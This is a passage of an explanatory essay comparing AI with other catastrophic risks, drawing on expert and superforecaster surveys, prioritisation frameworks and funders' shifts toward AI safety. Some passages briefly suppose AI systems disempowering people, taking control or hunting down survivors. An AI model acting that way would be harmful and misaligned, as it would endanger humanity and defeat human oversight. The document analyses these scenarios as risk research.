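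This could happen without any AI system seizing power and without AI improving in sudden jumps. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute" disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In "relative" disempowerment, people may remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and the direction of society. The second outcome would not count as a catastrophe in a survey that defines one as the death of 10% of humanity, but Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss of human potential.

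The obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises it against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they include only feedback that makes things worse and that the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition. History has more conflict and more reversals than these accounts allow.

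This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to fail, because companies and governments that hold back lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička is right that they haven't shown resistance would fail. Voters could tax AI or restrict its use long before they lost the power to do so. But resistance wouldn't necessarily make the world safer, and Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

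### Why the totals can't be added

Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the next century could go, and nine of them end in catastrophe. The numbers here are invented:

| What happens | Futures | Biological risk | AI risk | Failure of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes a virus with AI help and unscreened DNA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A virus escapes from a badly supervised laboratory | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
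| An AI system takes control by other means | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A biosecurity expert can correctly report a 5% risk, an AI researcher 7% and a scholar of institutions 5%. Adding these figures gives 17%, almost twice the true 9%, because some catastrophes are counted more than once. Pandemics with AI help, for example, are counted three times. The probability of at least one of two overlapping risks is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur. With 5% for biology, 7% for AI and 3% for the overlap, that gives 9%.

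Giving each disaster only one label corrects the total, but the rule for choosing labels can decide which risk ranks first. Biology leads AI by five to four if the three shared futures are labelled biology, but AI leads by seven to two if they are labelled AI. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest finding the main contributor to an accident and concentrating prevention there. They conclude that recognition software most needed improvement after a crash in which an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a pedestrian and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. In the pandemic, though, the attacker, the chatbot and the unscreened DNA were all necessary, so it's hard to say which contributed most.

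The same overlap appears in the 2025 biological-risk study. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. Compared with the 0.3% forecast, AI adds 0.95 percentage points. Compared with the 0.4% forecast for a world with safeguards, the lack of safeguards adds 0.85 points. The two add up to 1.8 points, more than the whole risk, because most of these epidemics need both a capable AI and missing safeguards and are therefore counted twice. Differences between medians are only approximate, but better data wouldn't remove the double counting.

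Forecasters face this choice whenever a survey lists risks separately. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Both experts and superforecasters considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. If some of them counted AI-designed pathogens under AI and others under biology, the ranking partly reflects how they sorted the cases. The organisers also asked about catastrophe from any cause, which avoids adding up overlapping risks but doesn't show which danger to work on.

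### Is the category too broad to be useful?

If AI can contribute to a pandemic, a nuclear war, a cyberattack and the slow decline of democracy, then "AI risk" may cover too much to help anyone decide what to do. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions combine. She replies that the world is this complicated, and that a simple story about one runaway machine leaves out too much. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she admits that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a collapse was near.

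Liu and colleagues give the critics some grounds for objection. Their table of vulnerabilities includes handshakes, the need for food and air, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. They concede that people can do little about the most basic of these, and keep them as a leftover class so that effort can go elsewhere.

Avin and colleagues have a better answer, because their broad scheme leads to a specific proposal. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war. This overlap is easy to miss when different specialists study each danger. They add that addressing several risks doesn't automatically make a measure a priority, since its cost and chance of working matter too.

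By this test, treating AI as a risk factor for pandemics is useful. It points to two measures, protecting models against misuse and screening DNA orders, and experts have estimated how much these would help together. It also doesn't matter whether an AI or a biosecurity budget funds them. Gradual disempowerment is harder to act on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, with no single culprit or defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after companies have adopted AI, by managing its use and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they propose measuring how much influence people still have. The share of national income that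 goes to wages would be an obvious first measure, since a lasting fall far below 60% would be an early sign that they were right.

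## AI's share of total catastrophic risk in forecasters' estimates

Researchers need the same people to estimate both the risk from AI and the risk of a catastrophe from any cause to work out AI's share of the total without double counting. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both estimates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and in a 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the tournament, AI made up roughly a quarter of the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 that superforecasters estimated, and about 60% of the total that experts estimated. In the LEAP survey, the median expert put AI's share at about 30% if AI progresses slowly and 67% if it progresses rapidly.

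### How the tournament worked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier contests had identified the superforecasters, planned the tournament in 2021 with the economist Ezra Karger. People often cited Ord's table, but Tetlock and Karger found no systematic survey of a large group about all the risks together. Karger described the project in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. They used the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe, and defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

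To find experts, the tournament's organisers contacted research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and two analysts assessed their publications and work history. Of the 80 experts chosen, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate change, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters, who had made accurate forecasts on topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold. One summary by the Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two totals, but 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's questions about AI, so there must have been more than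 80.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out, and had four stages. First, each person made forecasts alone. Then experts teamed up with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, to revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers combined these teams so that the two groups could argue directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. According to a reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

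The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts. As Astral Codex Ten explains, most of the prize money went to people who made persuasive arguments, correctly forecast nearer events, or correctly guessed what other participants would say. The organisers used the last method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions about years after 2030. If the typical superforecaster's answer is 2%, a guess of 3% scores better than a guess of 10%, whatever either forecaster believes about the risk. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they make better forecasts about 2100.

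### Nuclear war for catastrophe, AI for extinction

These were the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100:

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. The institute's funders had worried about information hazards (the danger that spreading an idea helps someone carry it out), so the organisers left these questions out of the team debates, and participants answered them only once.

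Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that roughly 1 in 6 AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 80 catastrophes from engineered pathogens. Astral Codex Ten points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and suggests that participants ranked AI highest for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some participants doubted that it would, arguing in the team debates that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them.

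The ranking also depends on the date. The superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, a fiftyfold difference. Their estimates for the period up to 2050 were 1.83% and 0.73%. Most of the nuclear risk comes from weapons that already exist, whereas the superforecasters evidently thought dangerous AI was still some way off.

### Where the two groups disagreed

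Both groups' medians for 2100 show how much the disagreement varied by subject:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |
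| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

In the experts' column, the AI estimates come only from the 30 or so AI experts who answered, the nuclear weapons estimates only from the nuclear experts, and the "any cause" estimates from all the experts in the tournament.

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other single danger, by almost 10 percentage points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction. According to the institute's announcement, they were closest on nuclear war, but this gap is also measured in percentage points, which makes disagreements about small probabilities look small. Nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear weapons was more than seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, nearly the same ratio as for AI. The disagreement about AI affects the total more because both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

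The groups agreed about asteroids and other non-human causes. Karger had thought the experts might simply be more worried about everything, or worse at handling tiny probabilities, and he took this agreement as evidence against both ideas. The evidence is fairly weak, because anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and two groups that look up the same figure will agree however well they judge probabilities. But it suggests that the groups disagree mainly about risks that have no historical record.

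General pessimism also seems to play some part. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks too. Someone who doubts that governments can handle dangerous technologies has a reason to worry about all three.

Estimates differ much more within each group than the medians differ between groups. One of the analysts, in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reports that superforecasters' first-stage estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%. For extinction by 2100, a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pools experts and superforecasters, leaving out seven people, and puts the 5th percentile at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. The two groups' medians differ only eightfold, so you can infer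 rather little about someone's view of AI from the fact that they are a superforecaster.

The people who scored best at predicting others' answers were less worried. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all of them. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82%, slightly below their group's 2.13%. This might be a reason to prefer the lower estimates, but the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. The tournament's short-run questions haven't favoured either side so far: by 2025, accuracy on them had almost no correlation with long-run estimates of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get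 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### AI's share in 2022

Dividing superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from AI by their median estimate of the risk from any cause gives AI 24% of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and 38% of the risk of extinction. The same calculation for experts gives 60% and 50%. The superforecasters' 38% falls between the 26% implied by the 2008 conference survey and the 60% in Ord's table.

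In the superforecasters' estimates, AI's share of the risk rises with the length of the forecast. AI accounts for about 1% of their estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. For extinction, the figures are 1%, 10% and 38%. AI's share is therefore ambiguous without a date and a severity, since estimates made by the same people in the same year range from 1% to 38%.

These shares are only approximate, because the two medians usually come from different forecasters. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

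| Forecaster | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 2% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Cleo | 9% | 12% | 75% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 75% |

Two of the three forecasters think AI accounts for at least three quarters of the total risk, and the median of the three forecasters' shares is 75%. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk gives only 20% (2% out of 10%). In other cases, dividing the medians can overstate AI's share.

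The experts' shares also combine estimates from different groups. The 12% for AI comes from the AI experts, while the 20% for any cause comes from all 80 experts, including those who study climate change and nuclear weapons. If AI experts are more worried about AI than the other experts are, the calculation overstates the share that all the experts together would give it. This mismatch may also be why the experts' share falls from 60% for catastrophe to 50% for extinction, while the superforecasters' share rises. It would be odd if the people who worry most about AI thought it accounted for a smaller share of the risk of extinction than of the risk of smaller disasters.

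"About a quarter" is a reasonable summary of AI's share of catastrophic risk in the superforecasters' estimates, but its share of extinction risk could be anywhere in a wide range. For catastrophe, the five dangers in their table add up to 7.98%, fairly close to the 9.05% they gave for any cause. AI's share is 27% of the first total and 24% of the second. For extinction, the five dangers add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for any cause, so AI's share is 81% of the first total but 38% of the second. Some of the missing risk may come from causes that aren't in the table, such as climate change or an unforeseen technology, but we can't tell how much because medians don't have to add up.

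The institute also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would distribute an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest portion on every question, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. The institute suggests that they may have thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but AI's funding fell further short of what it deserved. If so, a person can accept the lower estimates and still think that the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk.

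### The 2026 survey

The tournament collected its forecasts in a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel meant to track opinion as AI changes, through repeated surveys over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. Most of the experts are not machine-learning researchers. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 who answered that round: 97 think-tank research staff, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

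The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about catastrophe, with the same threshold as the tournament. The institute asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of an AI-caused catastrophe:

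| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters put the risk five times as high by 2050 and 2100 if progress is rapid, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

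These results are hard to compare with those from 2022, because the tournament's 12% covered every way AI might develop. To get a similar figure from LEAP, an expert would have to weight each scenario by its probability. Suppose an expert accepts the 2% and 10% estimates for 2100 and considers only those two scenarios. The overall risk is 4% if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, and 8% if it has a three-in-four chance. LEAP's question about the scenarios doesn't directly supply these weights, because panellists had to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress. The institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, and corrected this after readers noticed the mistake.

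Any weighted average of the two medians is below 12%, since even the rapid scenario gives only 10%. But AI experts didn't necessarily become less worried between 2022 and 2026. The earlier figure came from about 30 AI experts who had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, while the later estimates came from a panel that included many economists and policy researchers, who may never have been as worried.

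LEAP gives a better measure of AI's share because the same experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause. The institute divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for any cause, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. In the rapid scenario, the median estimates were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, and dividing those medians happens to give 67% too.

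A rough calculation suggests that the experts expected rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without changing the other risks much. With rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the total of 15% leaves about 5% for everything else. If everything else also comes to about 5% with slow progress, AI's 2% would be two sevenths of the total, or 29%, which is very close to the reported share. This expectation might seem strange to someone who thinks that powerful AI would make pandemics and wars more likely, or help prevent them.

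How the experts classified disasters probably explains part of this. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The question was about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and it is unclear whether that includes a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, so two experts could expect the same disasters and still report different shares. Calculating each expert's share separately avoids the problem with medians but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

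AI's share of the total also doesn't measure how large the risk is. An expert who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.02% and of a catastrophe from any cause at 0.03% gives AI the same 67% share as an expert who puts them at 20% and 30%.

### Whether the groups have moved closer

The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives estimates of catastrophe for the experts but not for the superforecasters, so it contains no update to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 2.13%.

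Experts and superforecasters now give similar estimates for smaller disasters. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

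Superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. LEAP has twice asked panellists how important AI will turn out to be compared with other technologies. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level (38%). By the eighth wave, they most often chose "technology of the century" (43%), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among experts who answered both times, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

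Opinion outside the institute's surveys moved in the same direction soon after the tournament. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten, while the chance of a catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 38%. AI's share roughly doubled, from 20% to 39%, over a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when the institute asked a few of the tournament's participants again in May 2023, most kept their original estimates.

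None of this shows that superforecasters now agree with experts about catastrophe. An event that kills 800 million people is 16 million times larger than one that kills 50, and a technology can be the most important of the century without killing anyone. In 2022, the tournament's participants also agreed fairly well about near-term AI progress, but their estimates of extinction still differed eightfold.

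The superforecasters' answers from that time suggest that some of the gap would remain even if they now expected powerful AI much sooner. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that could replace human labour completely or change the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, and the difference had grown from about 2 percentage points to 5.

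## How research institutes and funders divide effort between AI and other risks

The most likely catastrophe isn't always the best one for a funder to work on, because others may already be spending a lot to prevent it, or nobody may know how to. In 2014 a small group of American grantmakers ranked AI third among the catastrophic risks they might work on, behind pandemics and the deliberate cooling of the climate. The group, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Higher estimates of the risk explain only part of that change.

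### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual method for such choices comes from Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into Coefficient Giving. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into mathematical form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia entry on the method. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, explains how to use this version. It has three factors:

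| Factor | Question | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would extra resources solve? | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much would an extra dollar add to existing resources, in percentage terms? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

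Multiplying them gives the quantity a funder wants to know:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase to a small budget than to a large one.

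Here is an example with invented numbers. Risk A is ten times as likely as risk B but already receives a hundred times as much money. For both risks, each 1% increase in spending removes 0.02% of the danger.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 10% | 1% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
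| Share of the risk removed | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.0002 percentage points | 0.002 percentage points |

The extra million does ten times as much good against B, the less likely risk. This advantage would disappear once spending on B reached $100 million, so the formula can be used to decide where the next dollar should go, but not how to divide a whole budget. B would also lose its advantage if it were ten times harder to reduce than A.

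The method assumes diminishing returns, meaning that people take the best opportunities first and later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns normally diminish, and that each doubling of spending probably achieves about as much as the previous one. But some problems may need a large effort before anything works, and for those a tiny existing budget is no advantage. A problem may also be neglected for a good reason, for example because experts looked at it and saw nothing useful to do.

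How broadly a problem is defined also affects its score. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, "screening DNA orders" could score higher or lower than "AI safety" depending on how narrowly someone defines AI safety, and some definitions might include screening.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. Researchers can count the dollars already going to nuclear security, but nobody has data on how much each extra dollar reduces the chance of nuclear war. Researchers have even less evidence for AI, so two people who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about whether reducing it deserves more money.

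### The research institutes

Research institutes divide their effort less formally than funders do. Their priorities depend on what their founders feared, whom they can hire and who will pay. Six of the best known differ a good deal in how much attention they give to AI:

| Institute | Founded | Founding purpose | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 1945 | Warn the public about nuclear weapons | One of several threats |
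| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Study the largest questions about humanity's future | A main subject from about 2011 until it closed in 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Compare catastrophic risks and find ways to reduce them | One of its main topics |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Study threats to human survival, especially from technology | One of several programmes |
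| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Steer powerful technologies away from extreme harm | The main subject |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | 2017 | Prepare to feed people after a global disaster | Marginal |

The Future of Humanity Institute turned to AI gradually. Sandberg (2024), a researcher there, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its first major project, with European Union funding, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. By 2010 the staff thought that catastrophic risks and AI would matter more in the coming years than enhancement. Bostrom, the founder, started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years.

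Its staff later concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, since companies and governments would still have to use it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021. Other researchers worked on biological risks, and during the Covid pandemic they gave several governments forecasts and policy analysis.

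The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who admits to some bias, blames bureaucracy. He says that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's bank account. Nothing in his account of the closure suggests that the university objected to the work on AI.

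The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is closely linked to the Oxford institute, whose administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Centre's first executive director. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre partly because they were worried about AI. Its researchers also study biological, environmental and nuclear dangers, and they have done much of the work on how risks interact, including the classification by Avin and colleagues.

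Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank that looks for practical ways to reduce several risks at once. Its subjects include nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. In 2020 it counted 72 active projects around the world that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, has concentrated on bringing AI researchers into the debate. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research, and researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million from the first round of grants. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised another open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It has also funded research on the effects of nuclear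 war.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has moved in the other direction, from a single danger to many. Its Doomsday Clock was at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first tests of thermonuclear weapons, and at 17 minutes in 1991, when the Cold War ended. In 2020 it was at 100 seconds, as Beard and Torres recount. On 27 January 2026 the *Bulletin* set it to 85 seconds, the closest yet. The accompanying statement covered nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. It described AI largely as worsening other dangers, through military use, the design of pathogens and the spread of false information. The clock setting reflects the *Bulletin*'s alarm about all these threats together, and nobody can convert it into a probability or work out AI's share.

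ALLFED pays less attention to what causes a catastrophe and more to how people could eat if sunlight dimmed or electricity failed around the world. Its researchers study foods such as seaweed and protein grown from natural gas. Its founder, David Denkenberger, also co-wrote the classification of AI catastrophes.

### How Coefficient Giving came to favour AI

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has published its reasons for choosing between risks since its early days as part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

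The field had little money when it began. GiveWell (2014) found that the few organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general had budgets totalling only a few million dollars a year. Later that year, Berger estimated in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk on which they spent as much as $10 million a year.

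Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on solar geoengineering second, and AI third. The American government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but he thought a modest amount from philanthropists might influence how the government used its much larger budget. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. He thought it might be useful if climate change turned out worse than expected, and that governments needed rules for it because even a small country might be able to afford it.

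He considered nuclear weapons as dangerous as his top three but passed them over because the area was more crowded. Large volcanic eruptions worried him more than asteroids did, but he passed over them too because nobody could prevent them and scientists had little ability to predict them.

Berger had doubts about AI mostly because he thought the majority of academic AI researchers didn't see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. His colleague Karnofsky added a note saying that the stakes justified work on AI even if the work had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

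The 2015 conference in Puerto Rico removed much of this doubt. Open Philanthropy called it "a major update" because the open letter showed that a wide variety of experts thought AI posed real risks and that useful research could begin. But Musk's gift made it harder to tell how much more money AI research needed. Biosecurity still ranked first, partly because it suited a full-time specialist and Open Philanthropy was ready to hire one.

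AI became a major priority the following year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced a larger commitment to AI than to any other area, mainly in senior staff time. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He did not think a globally catastrophic AI accident had "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take precautions. But he argued that even a fairly small probability mattered when the stakes were so large and so few people were working on the problem.

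Recent spending is on a different scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals:

| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected for the whole year) | Over $150 million (part of the year) |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment. The leadership seems not to have foreseen this growth. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that spending on AI might not increase dramatically that year.

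The organisation gives far less detail about other catastrophic risks. Its separate fund for work outside its AI and biosecurity programmes has given more than $400 million. But according to the fund's web page, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, even this fund focuses mainly on advanced AI and bioengineering, so the $400 million should not be counted as spending on the risks from nuclear war, volcanoes or asteroids.

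### 80,000 Hours and its turn towards AGI

80,000 Hours influences people's career choices more than donors' giving. It began ranking AI as the most pressing problem in 2016 but continued to publish advice on many others. In April 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that its active work would concentrate on AGI. It argued that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people still had time to influence the laws and norms around it.

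80,000 Hours said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, though its old articles on other subjects stayed online. It would still list such jobs on its job board, but more selectively, and would still cover pandemics and other dangers where AI makes them worse. The charity called this shift a bet and accepted that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected. It suggested that someone else might start a career service for nuclear security or biosecurity.

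The announcement originally referred to "AGI by 2030". In January 2026 the charity changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It did not reverse its strategy, and in a strategy document from May, 80,000 Hours (2026) still called dangers from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It listed AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks made worse by AI. It said it would change course if it stopped believing AI was the top problem.

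The charity 80,000 Hours is growing as it narrows its focus. According to its *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, it had reached 50 staff and added two chapters on AI to its career guide.

### Higher estimates or better opportunities

During the move to AI, the expected date of AGI changed more clearly than estimates of the danger. 80,000 Hours gave earlier AGI as a main reason for its new strategy, and Coefficient Giving gives the same reason for its faster spending. The documents only partly support the explanation that funders moved because they came to think AI more dangerous. Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016 while doubting that a catastrophic accident was likely, and Ord said in 2024 that none of his estimates had moved very far.

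If advanced AI arrives sooner, the risk within any fixed period is higher, even if AI is no more dangerous once it arrives. Funding also becomes more urgent, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Berger, who ranked AI third in 2014, is now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. In the 2026 letter he writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI, and that for several years he half expected progress to slow down. It didn't, and the people who had predicted rapid progress were more accurate than he was.

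The other explanation is that organisations went where they could find money and staff. The Future of Humanity Institute's history is some evidence against a simple version of this. It began turning to AI in 2011, but according to Sandberg, its income rose substantially only after *Superintelligence* came out. Its main funders up to 2016 were an Oxford research school, an insurance company and private donors, who together gave a little over £4 million. Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million in 2018 alone.

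Money had more influence on the choice of subjects in the institute's early years, when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg says that staff sometimes took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The insurance company paid for a study of whether insurers that relied on the same disaster models might fail together. He thinks the study was useful but not a natural fit. Once larger grants came without such conditions, the institute could hire for the subjects it considered most important. But it never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because the faculty limited and then froze hiring.

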